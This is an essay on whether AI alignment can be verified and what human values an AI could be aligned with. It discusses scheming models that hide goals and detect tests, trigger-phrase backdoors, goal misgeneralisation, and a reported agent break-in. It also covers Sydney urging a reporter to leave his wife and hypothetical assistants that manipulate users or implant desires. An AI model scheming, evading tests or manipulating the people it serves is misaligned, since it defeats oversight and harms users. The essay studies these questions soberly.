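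Arvan thinks giving the model a better goal wouldn't help. Developers might program it to do what is best for humanity, but it could learn a harmful interpretation of that goal and show no sign of it. Looking inside the model wouldn't help either, because researchers can only observe it in a tiny sample of the situations it could face. For example, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so researchers can only have one pretend to control critical infrastructure and hope it would behave the same way if the control were real. Arvan adds that models detect when someone is testing them, and that a model with harmful goals would do best to hide them.

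Arvan overstates how little we can know, since we can be sure that an image classifier with no access to the date won't change its answers in 2050. But language models can often infer the date, and they act in far more varied situations, so his argument still applies to the systems he has in mind.

The academic paper behind the article makes the stronger claim that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned than aligned, because infinitely more misaligned functions fit the evidence. But the fact that tests can't distinguish an aligned function from a misaligned one doesn't show that the misaligned one is more likely.

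### The same is true of people

The tu quoque reply is aimed at the claim that we can't know whether an AI system is aligned. It goes like this, where an agent is either a person or a machine:

1. Everything anyone has observed an AI system do fits a harmless goal, and also fits a goal that will lead it to do harm later.
2. If everything we have observed an agent do fits both kinds of goal, we can't know that the agent is trustworthy.
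3. Everything anyone has observed a person do also fits both kinds of goal.
4. So we can't know that any person is trustworthy.
5. But we do know that some people are trustworthy.
6. So step 2 is false, and it can't be used against AI systems either.

The reply that people are in the same position takes a principle Arvan relies on and shows that it leads to a false conclusion. This makes it better than many replies of the form "the same is true of you," which only accuse someone of hypocrisy. A smoker who tells you not to smoke may be a hypocrite, but he is right.

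Arvan might deny step 5, but this reply depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowledge requires ruling out every alternative, we don't know that the nurse is trustworthy. But we also don't know that bread will nourish us tomorrow, and we don't think it reckless to eat it. Ignorance in this sense is therefore no reason for alarm about AI. If knowledge requires only good evidence, we do know that some people are trustworthy, and step 2 is false.

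He would do better to argue that our evidence about the nurse includes what we know of other people, and that we have less evidence of this kind about networks. This is a sensible argument, but to make it he would have to give up step 2, because he would be granting that we can know someone is trustworthy even though her record fits a sinister goal. He would also need a claim about networks that researchers could test but that invented functions can't support.

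So the reply defeats one argument for worrying about AI, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, since the conclusion of a bad argument can still be true.

### Police for machines

Arvan accepts part of the parallel. He suggests that we can adequately align AI only in the ways we adequately align people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter or correct bad behaviour. So he seems to think we can live with agents whose goals we can't verify, which is less bleak than his claim that alignment is a fool's errand.

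However, Arvan's argument also applies to his own remedy, deterrence. Suppose a model has backed down every time someone threatened to shut it off. Its record fits "back down when threatened", but it also fits "back down when threatened until 2050". If we can never predict from a finite record what a model will do, we can't predict that deterrence will work. To defend deterrence, Arvan has to allow that past behaviour is some guide to the future, in which case safety tests may be some guide too.

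Deterrence also has practical limits. *AI Survival Stories*, in a set of replies to critics, points out that it works only if the two sides are somewhat comparable in power. Police can deter a burglar because they can catch him and lock him up, but people may be unable to threaten AI systems vastly more powerful than they are. Arvan's remedy could therefore fail in the case he fears most. Deterrence also requires us to know something about what the system wants, since a fine deters only those who want to keep their money.

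### Counting the functions that fit

Arvan's stronger claim, that misalignment is always far more likely, relies on counting, which is difficult when the lists are infinite. For every date, there is a function that tells the truth until then and lies afterwards, and another that tells the truth in English until then and in French afterwards, which is odd but harmless. We can pair each harmful function with a harmless one, so counting doesn't show that either kind is more common. To say that one kind is more likely, we need to know how likely training is to produce each.

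A more careful counting argument concerns scheming, or behaving well during training in order to gain power later and pursue some other goal. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes a version from *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. In this version, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will score well as a means to that goal. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

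Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network has to learn a fairly specific function to get new questions right, but one that has merely memorised its training examples can give any answers to new questions. More possible networks therefore memorise than generalise. By the parody's reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that memorises. Engineers call this failure overfitting, and many once expected it in any network with more weights than training examples.

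In one experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 such questions, and 19,999 possible answers to each, from 0 to 19,998. The training set contained 992 of the questions. The number of functions that get all 992 right, and do anything whatever with the rest, is:

> 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

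Only one of these functions is addition, and the rest are quus-like alternatives. The share that get even half of the new sums right is so small that standard high-precision software couldn't calculate it. If training had picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly have failed on the new sums. It generalised to them, but they weren't longer than the sums it was trained on. Most of the networks that Barman and colleagues tested failed on longer sums, so generalising to some new cases doesn't guarantee generalising to all of them.

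Networks can compute the bad functions, as shown by work from Tom Goldstein and colleagues that Belrose and Pope cite. Goldstein's team added a reward for wrong answers on a separate set of examples, and got networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. In one comparison, the bad networks got less than 53% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%, while ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5%. The bad networks had weights quite similar to those of the good one. Somebody could therefore make a bad network on purpose, but ordinary training avoids them.

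### What should we count?

Both the argument about schemers and the parody rely on the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat all the possibilities as equally likely unless we have some reason to favour one. Belrose and Pope object that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. For a die, we could count six, one for each face, or we could count every angle at which it might come to rest. If every angle were equally likely, we would often see dice balanced on their corners. We could also say that either a thing happens or it doesn't, and give everything a probability of 50%.

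*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later forum post, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle. Now draw a line at random from one point on the circle to another. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how we choose the line:

| How we choose the line | Chance that it is longer than a side |
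|---|---|
| Pick both of its ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a radius at random, then a point along it, and draw the line through that point at right angles to the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a point at random inside the circle and make it the middle of the line | 1/4 |

Each method treats something different as equally likely, and none is the only correct way to choose a line at random. With AI, we could similarly count the functions a network might compute, the goals we can describe in words, or the possible settings of its weights.

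Counting programs instead of functions can reverse the result. Suppose every program is a string of exactly 1,000 ones and zeros. If a rule for addition takes up 200 of them, the other 800 can be useless filler, so 2^800 different programs contain the rule. If a memorised list of answers takes up 900, only 2^100 programs contain the list. Addition is a single function, but far more programs contain the rule for it than contain the list. Some critics of Belrose and Pope say that serious arguments about scheming were always about programs, or about how complex a goal is, so a parody about functions doesn't apply to them. If so, those arguments depend on whether a schemer is simpler than an honest model. Belrose and Pope doubt that anyone has a notion of simplicity that could settle this.

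Even a count that everyone agrees on may be misleading. In the discussion below the forum post, its author considers all the sets of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. He supposes that most of these animals would be blobs of brain without legs. Real animals of that intelligence usually have legs, because evolution didn't pick their DNA at random. He still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train real systems.

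### Bob's restaurant

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that he favours a looser argument. He argues that many different goals could lead a model to scheme and we don't know which goals training favours, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He admits that this argument isn't rigorous, but denies that the parody's failure refutes it.

Carlsmith says we can learn that networks don't overfit without learning much about whether they scheme. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. Then we learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but Carlsmith doesn't think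 this should change our minds much about his dinner.

The evidence about overfitting would bear on scheming if we knew what kind of function training favours and could show that schemers don't compute functions of that kind. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has shown this. Training may favour networks that go on as they did before, but in a sense a schemer does that too, since it pursues the same hidden goal throughout. Belrose and Pope suggest that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. This is a better kind of argument than counting, but it isn't conclusive. Betley and colleagues produced a model whose behaviour changed dramatically after a certain phrase, though they had put the phrase into its training, so we can't tell how often such a trigger would arise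 by itself.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that future systems will start scheming without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parody can't support such a low number, since it shows only that counting possible goals doesn't show that scheming is likely. Counting misleads about people too, since countless terrible goals are compatible with a well-behaved childhood, yet most well-behaved children don't turn out to have been waiting for a chance to act on them. But people do misrepresent themselves when they apply for jobs or run for office, so the comparison with people gives us some reason to take scheming seriously.

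Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit, according to a classifier trained on past cases. They expect it to find plans that merely fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the room constantly and never operate. Someone who thought the program's goal was to avoid lawsuits might instead fear that it would blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Carlsmith objects that goals sometimes explain behaviour, as when he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. If people can have goals that guide their plans, AI systems might too. But harmful advice in 2050 would be just as bad whether or not AI systems have such goals.

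### How bad would a wrong goal be?

Anyone who wants to single out AI needs a premise that is true only of AI systems, or much more true of them than of people. The obvious candidate is that we have less evidence about how networks extend what they have learned than about how people do. This is a reason to expect surprises, but a surprise can be trivial. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a system that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned.

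He argues against the claim that AI systems will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To show that AI systems will disempower humanity, we have to establish that they would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would accept that result. Most people want some money and a few would rob a bank for it, but very few try to take over the world.

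Thorstad reviews the usual evidence that goals can go wrong after training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One system learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were common, then destroyed whole forests elsewhere. He concludes that no known example is nearly as severe as the argument requires, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects systems, like people, to make fewer such errors as they learn from a wider range of situations.

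He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but a person can understand that and still carry it out. The effects of training the same model on insecure code suggest that broad training doesn't rule out surprising changes in what a model says, though those changes fall far short of disempowering humanity. We can't learn much from the absence of such a catastrophe, since no system has yet had enough power to cause one.

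An AI system can do serious damage without threatening everyone, and people can recognise that damage even if they don't agree about the system's goal. In August 2026, for example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, but said only what *seemed* to have motivated them.

### Power, copies and new situations

Doubt about a person's or an AI's goals matters more when they have more power. A nurse could harm the patients on her ward before someone stopped her, which is why hospitals lock up dangerous drugs and record who takes them. If an AI system gave medical advice to a hundred million people, or ran the electrical grid, a small chance of a harmful goal would be much harder to accept. But power by itself doesn't distinguish AI from people, since we would be just as worried about a man who controlled the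 grid alone.

Copying does distinguish them. Suppose that each of a thousand nurses has a 1% chance of some hidden flaw that will make her dangerous in 2050, and that these chances are independent. We should expect about ten dangerous nurses, whom the other 990 can stop. The chance that all thousand are dangerous is:

> 0.01^1,000 = 10^−2,000

Now suppose a hospital uses a thousand copies of one network, which has a 1% chance of such a flaw. The average number of dangerous copies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none is dangerous and a 1% chance that all are. If all are, no sound copy is left to notice the problem. People sometimes fail together too, for example when they obey the same order or believe the same propaganda, but they are never as alike as copies of a file.

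A reader's comment on one of Carlsmith's essays warns against treating copies as a single agent. Intelligent people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Anyone who plans a violent takeover also has to tell others, and each of them might expose the plan. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would conspire, but copies with the same flaw can cause harm together without conspiring. If each copy gives harmful advice once the date is after 2050, they will all start at the same time. A flaw triggered by an unusual phrase would affect only the copies that encounter that phrase.

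Copying also has an advantage. Developers who find a flaw in one copy have found it in every copy and can repair them all at once, which a hospital cannot do with its staff.

The last candidate is novelty, the best part of Arvan's argument. An AI system may one day be in a position to take control of something important, and its developers can't rehearse this without giving it real control. If the system can tell a rehearsal from the real thing, we may not be able to predict what it will do even after many successful rehearsals.

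This is a smaller problem than predicting what the system would do in every possible situation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI system can be safe without sharing people's long-term aims or their way of thinking about right and wrong, as long as it rejects harmful options whenever it gets the chance to take them. A system that would behave terribly only in situations that never arise is still safe in practice. But some situations that do arise will be new, and for those we have to rely on what we know about how such systems generalise.

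People face new situations too, and nobody can be sure how an honest official would behave with absolute power, but history at least records what many people did when they got it. That record isn't reassuring, which suggests that comparing people with machines could add to the worry rather than weaken it.

### Would you trust a person with that much power?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people who worry about AI are unfair to it. As Carlsmith reconstructs his argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, these people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both claims, so he regards the extra fear as prejudice in favour of one's own group. He expects developers to make AIs that think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into jobs designed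 for humans, and he expects laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain us. He also thinks human values will change enormously even without AI, as they have in the past.

Carlsmith doubts that AIs will have values like ours just because they can do our jobs. He also doubts that laws will protect people if AIs hold most of the real power, which is the same problem Arvan's police would have. He finds the point about future humans more troubling. One can answer that our values have changed for good reasons. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might agree and be glad that people had abolished it. But Hanson thinks values change mainly through competition, chance and new technology rather than reasoning. If so, the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by us even after careful reflection, and we might be equally horrified by our descendants. Anyone who wants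 to control AIs' values for this reason seems to have the same reason to control future people's values, which makes Carlsmith uncomfortable.

In his next essay, Carlsmith applies the case against AI to people alive now. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a very powerful agent whose values differed even slightly from ours might create a world with almost nothing of value in it. Two sets of values can agree on ordinary cases and disagree on extreme ones. For example, nearly every moral view condemns stealing from the poor, but a utilitarian and a religious believer with unlimited power might create very different worlds. Carlsmith also has friends who would be happy with one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future, an eternity spent repeating a single perfect experience.

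If small differences in values are so dangerous, none of us should trust anyone else with unlimited power. I shouldn't even trust myself next year, since I might read a book that changes my values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do a decent job of running the universe, and that it may be a mistake to judge anyone by such an extreme standard. Before AI, people with different values could live together peacefully because nobody had enough power to impose their values on everyone else. Seen this way, alignment is partly about the balance of power.

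We already apply this kind of distrust to people. Countries hold elections, courts can overrule ministers, and companies hire auditors, although most ministers and accountants are honest. Someone can want similar checks on AI systems without claiming that an AI's goals are less definite than a minister's or harder to discover. So treating people and machines alike can lead to more caution about both.

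Carlsmith warns that spreading power among many AI systems wouldn't be enough to protect people. If none of the systems cared about us and we had nothing to offer them, they might keep one another in check and still treat us badly, so people who want a good future need some power of their own.

A reader of that essay objects that we shouldn't assume every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. If they all did, we would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion, because we would each have a larger share of the power. The reader doubts this, and also doubts that it would be worse to live among 80 billion agents with human-level ability, most of them AIs. He accepts that things could go very badly if the AIs were warlike, stayed outside our culture or united against us.

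## If human values are indeterminate, what can an AI be aligned with?

Elections and audits help people who want different things to live together. But an AI system still has to act, and developers usually hope it will act on what people want. Some hope it can learn this by watching us. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what she is trying to achieve. The usual method assumes that she chooses the best means to her ends, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. They forget things, plan badly and offer more for a keyboard because their social security number ends in 90. A program that ignores these mistakes will infer wants they don't have.

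*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a program can't use a person's behaviour alone to learn both what she wants and how she errs in pursuing it, even if the program knows what she would do in every possible situation.

### Three explanations of a slice of cake

A policy says what a person does in each situation she could be in. A reward function says how much she values each action in each situation, as a number from −1 to 1. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her intelligence and all of her biases. To explain her behaviour, we need a planner and a reward function that together produce her policy:

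> planner(reward) = policy

Suppose that a woman in a canteen takes cake when she could have had salad. Each row of this table explains her choice:

| What she is like | Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest value |
| Perfectly anti-rational, and dislikes cake | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest value |
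| Acts by reflex, and values nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the values are |

Watching her for longer won't help, because we can extend each row to everything she would ever do. If she takes salad on Friday, the anti-rational woman must dislike Friday's salad more than Friday's cake. Even the first row becomes silly when extended this way. It gives a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she never makes a mistake.

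Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function will fit a person's behavior, as long as we choose a suitable planner. For example, she might care only about visiting Panama but be so confused that she eats cake instead. The small network that got ten sums wrong raised the same difficulty, since we could match its answers to any goal by counting whichever answers didn't fit as errors.

An AI system that has to act without knowing which reward function is right can't eliminate the risk of falling far short by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best available policy by at least half of the largest possible amount.

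### Why the simplest explanation can be a silly one

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation. Suppose the shortest description of everything the woman would do is a million bits long. To turn it into the third explanation, we only need to add "she does this whatever the values are", which might take another hundred bits. The explanations in the other two rows need similarly short additions, such as "the value is 1 for whatever she does" and "take the highest".

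No explanation can be much shorter than these. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy, so the two together must contain about a million bits as well.

Most of us would accept the explanation that she likes cake, also cares about her health, and gives in when she is tired. That explanation probably takes more than a million bits, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each one is. For Ariely's students, it would have to specify how much of each price was bias, and why the bias was stronger for chocolates than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and one person's judgements change over time, so the explanation would have to record one set of judgements out of many. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture.

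They do prove a related result. The sensible explanation of the nurse is that she wants her patients to recover. If we reverse the sign of every value, and replace her planner with one that treats each value as the old planner treated its opposite, the two changes cancel out. The nurse behaves exactly as before, but on this explanation she wants her patients to suffer and always fails to make them suffer. This explanation is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one.

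Both results assume a programming language that can express steps such as "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but only by building the answer into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring a simple reward function or a simple planner wouldn't help, since each row of the table has at least one of these.

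Lewis's preference for natural properties gives us a reason to reject a taste for cake that turns into a taste for salad in 2050. But avoiding cake is as natural a goal as getting it, so we need another reason to reject the interpretation of the woman as anti-rational.

### What an observer has to assume

People judge every day what others want and when they've made a mistake, and they often agree. Since the proof applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions are about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, if a man drops his cake and swears, we assume that he didn't want to drop it.

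Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this is hopeless, because a program given a few assumptions of the right kind might learn the rest from data. But engineers have to supply those assumptions, and nobody has written down the ones that people use.

A program might learn more by looking at how someone reaches a decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may have a stronger one. She calls his bet. If she wants his money, she has probably worked out the odds from the cards. If she wants to seduce him by letting him win, she has probably judged from his manner that he will. She makes the same call with either motive, even though the value she places on winning this hand would be exactly opposite.

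If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* a half. But we could tell the two apart only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stood for that, and nothing in Alice's brain has a label. Researchers who find a feature for Texas inside a language model have the same problem of establishing that it really stands for Texas.

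None of this proves that human values are indeterminate. Armstrong and Mindermann write as if each person has a true reward function, and show that behaviour and simplicity can't identify it. There may still be a fact about what the woman in the canteen wants, and people may know it through shared assumptions.

### Is "human values" any worse than "plus"?

Someone might think there is no such fact for either of two reasons. The sceptic's reason is that "human values" could always stand for something quus-like, such as human values until 2050 and their reverse afterwards. The other is ordinary indeterminacy.

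The sceptic's argument makes "human values" no more indeterminate than "plus". Engineers have built calculators for decades without first answering Kripke's sceptic. If nothing makes "plus" stand for addition, then there is no fact about whether any calculator adds, and alignment has the same problem as everything else people try to do.

Quine thought that nothing in a villager's behaviour settles whether he means rabbits or rabbit stages. But he said people can still talk, because in practice we end such questions by taking the words of our own language at face value. So if someone asks what AI should be aligned with, we can answer "human values", just as we can say that "plus" stands for plus.

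That states the target well enough, but it doesn't help a machine hit it, because the machine may not apply words to new cases as we do. Wittgenstein's pupil also took "add 2" at face value, and he wrote 1004 after 1000. Experiments like the ones on long sums could test whether a network extends the word "help" as people would. But the researchers in those experiments already knew the right answers, and people may not have settled on an answer about values for the machine to match.

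*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, developers train a system to be transparent, which they take to mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later learns to give clear and convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers, so it is still transparent in one sense but not in another. In the second, developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it does anything important. The assistant then cultivates so much trust that its users consent to things they would once have refused.

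These cases resemble Dennett's tribe, whose word "glug" had a meaning that didn't determine whether it covered acetylene. Both ways of extending "consent" are sensible, so people who take the word at face value could adopt either one. Spizzirri argues that retraining the system won't help, because the people who rate its answers still use the old concept. This seems too pessimistic, since judges regularly decide how an old word applies to a new case, and afterwards everyone can use the word more precisely. But judges take time, and a system that acts before they decide will have chosen a reading itself.

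### A person with several minds about it

Ordinary indeterminacy is harder to dismiss, because people contradict themselves about cases that really arise. Everyone who can add agrees about 68 + 57, but the nurse judges comforting lies differently on Friday than she did on Monday, and the people in the park defended opinions they had rejected minutes earlier.

Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in thinking that some of these conflicts have no solution. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so some choices between them always sacrifice something important. If he was right, no utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function ranks all outcomes in a single order. Written principles don't avoid the problem either. Spizzirri says an instruction to be helpful and harmless states the conflict between helping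 and avoiding harm without resolving it.

In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks what it would mean to align a machine with someone whose values are indeterminate. Kulveit describes a person as a set of parts that want different things, and a process that turns those wants into decisions. A machine could align itself with the decisions or with the parts, and Kulveit gives an unpleasant example of each.

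In the first case, you ask an AI assistant to make you more productive at work. Your friends, family and sport also take up your attention, so the assistant sets about making you care less about them. It has done what you asked for but undermined most of what you want.

In the second case, you ask the assistant to book a holiday for you and your partner. The assistant works out that you stay with him only because you are afraid of living alone, and that you would leave after years of reflection. So it books somewhere horrible to try to make you quarrel and break up. It has served your deeper wants but ignored your decision.

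A machine might instead learn to represent the whole person, including her internal conflicts, and then think on her behalf with much more computing power. Kulveit objects that some wants are easier to represent and calculate than others, and might come to dominate for that reason alone.

Kulveit also reinterprets the failure of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which in 2023 told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He stayed with his wife and published a great story. Kulveit says that if the reporter really wanted a shocking story, the chatbot served him rather well. This stretches the word "aligned", since anything newsworthy, including a crime, can give a reporter a story. But the example supports Kulveit's warning that, unless developers say how a machine should treat conflicting wants, almost anything it does will count as aligned with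 some of them.

### What would you want if you knew more?

Perhaps people disagree with themselves because they are ignorant, tired or in a hurry. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and that it should act only where these wishes agree. He calls this coherent extrapolated volition.

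Some idealising is harmless. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy. The puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing, and if Alfred knew this, he would stop worrying about its happiness. We can say he was mistaken about how to get what he wanted without saying he had the wrong values.

Improvement is harder to define when information changes the values themselves. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or bad logic turns its readers into egoists, and you, an altruist, learn that it would do the same to you. Does the better-informed version of you read it? You may well call it brainwashing now, but if you read it, you will think that it opened your eyes.

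No human brain could hold all the relevant information, so Carlsmith gives his idealised self a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. It can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and it admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He would, by hypothesis, prefer the lights if he became the galactic self, but he can't tell whether that self has discovered something precious or lost its way.

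To decide, he needs to know which ways of idealising him are right. He could rely on his present opinions about this, but they may not give a clear answer, and it is unclear why they should outrank his present liking for puppies. He could rely on the opinions of his idealised self, but then he has to say which one, and each might endorse the procedure that produced it.

We can still idealise in small steps. The nurse can sleep, read the patient's notes and talk to his family before she decides what to tell him, and she would approve of each step before and after taking it. She may then know what to do, or she may know much more and still be torn. Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever to approximate their idealised selves, and have to make themselves into someone in particular, often here and now. A machine that extrapolated the nurse's values to the end would be deciding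 for her who she becomes.

Kulveit thinks that extrapolated volition at least addresses the right problem, but that nobody has turned it into something engineers could use to train a system.

### Doing without true values

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI safety, thinks the search is for the wrong thing. Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* is a series of essays about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what you care about once you start optimising it. For example, trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring may teach them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. In the usual account of the same problem in AI, people have true values, a machine learns a slightly wrong copy of them, and it pursues that copy, creating a world that satisfies the copy but not the people.

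In the last essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner denies that there are any true values for the copy to differ from. People are physical systems, and we have to choose a model of a person to say what she wants. Several models may fit equally well, and Steiner thinks they can all be acceptable, rather than rival guesses about a hidden truth. A machine should aim for somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that we could reasonably attribute to people, which is a much larger target than a single point.

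Steiner's machine can still go wrong. It might model people in ways they object to, or resolve disagreements between models in ways they dislike. It might also push the world into a state so strange that the models no longer agree about anything. Yudkowsky's idealised people might find something wonderful there that we can't yet appreciate. Steiner thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down in such a state, so a machine should avoid it.

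One could accept most of this and still believe that people have true values. The fact that several models fit a person shows only that the evidence underdetermines their values, and Steiner doesn't follow Kripke in ruling out, one by one, further facts that might settle the matter. But the advice to keep to what the models agree on doesn't depend on denying that true values exist. A machine that can't find out which model is correct has the same reason to follow it.

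A reader of the essay objects that a machine can't always stay close to the familiar, because the future won't resemble the past, especially if we ask machines to invent new technologies, and sometimes every option is strange. The machine would then have to rely on what people want it to do when their other wants don't determine what it should do, and it would need a model of those wishes too. Steiner admits that this is circular but finds it acceptable. Kulveit is less satisfied, and expects that people's wants and their wishes about those wants could settle into many different combinations. If so, the machine's starting point would determine which one people ended up with.

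### Following instructions

Developers could also aim for less than an exact match with human values. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* contrasts two projects, using Yudkowsky's terms. A "sovereign" AI would want exactly what people would want after their values were extrapolated, so they could let it run the universe without being able to correct it. A "corrigible" AI needn't share their values exactly, but it follows instructions and lets people change it or shut it off. Carlsmith thinks developers should try to build a corrigible AI.

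On his account, an instruction-following AI should check whether each available action follows its instructions. If told to make money without breaking the law, it refuses any profitable action that is illegal, as an honest person refuses to lie. It doesn't try to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, because that would give it a reason to resist being shut off.

Having an AI follow instructions reduces the damage from ordinary indeterminacy. A sovereign AI needs an answer to every question people haven't settled, including those nobody has thought of yet. If the nurse asks an instruction-following AI to draft a reply to her patient, it can write a frank one and a gentle one and let her choose. She may still be unsure, as she was before she asked.

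Instructions can be indeterminate too, because people can't foresee every case. One reader of Kulveit's post suggests that an AI should do what it is told and cause no damage, since damage is easier to define than human values. Another replies with hard cases, such as whether a person dies if someone copies her mind into a computer and discards her body, or whether it is harm to lengthen someone's leg bones because he wants to be taller. The second reader is right that "damage" has borderline cases, but most ways of hurting people clearly count as damage.

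Instructions can also conflict. Kulveit supposes that Microsoft told its chatbot to avoid offending people, to do what the user wants and to be engaging. A user might want something offensive, and declaring love to a user would count as engaging, so someone has to say which instruction comes first.

Carlsmith worries more about a different conflict. People will want some AI systems to pursue long-term goals very persistently, and also to respect limits that get in the way. The better a system is at pursuing its goals, the more it has to gain from finding a way around those limits. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on machines smarter than us, with strange motives, to turn down chances to take power, although he thinks it might work.

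### A target that the machine can move

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists five possible targets for alignment, which the philosopher Iason Gabriel had distinguished: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Großmann argues that none of them is well defined, and that human intentions and values don't define a unique, static target because they differ between people, conflict within each person and change over time.

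We have to choose a target for an AI beforehand, instead of judging it by its results. To explain why, Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Its users would have been delighted. But if transformers caused a disaster decades later, we would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along, though nobody at the time could have found anything wrong with it.

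One proposal is to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, which doesn't require everyone to hold the same values. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but says that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That may still be progress, because people who disagree bitterly about taxes often agree that an election should decide the matter.

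The machine can also change what people want, which Großmann calls performative target shift. For example, as people get used to AI systems that act on their own, they may become more willing to accept them. Armstrong and Mindermann show how a machine could have a reason to do this deliberately. Suppose it can leave a person as she is, and so give her results worth 10 by her present values. Or it can implant a new desire that is very easy to satisfy. It is 99% sure that an implanted desire doesn't count as what she really wants. But if the desire does count, the results are worth 2,000, and if not, they are still worth 9 by her old values. On average, implanting it gives:

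> 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 9 = 28.91

This is nearly three times as much as leaving her alone. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is hard to avoid for a machine that only maximises its best estimate of how well it satisfies people. Even a machine that ignored implanted desires would gain by taking decisions away from someone who makes mistakes.

Changes in human values are less of a problem when the machine doesn't cause them. The nurse's views about honesty may change as she gets older, and a machine can adapt to them. For changes the machine does cause, we have to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. People already do this for advertisers and doctors, though not very precisely.

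### What an indefinite target can rule out

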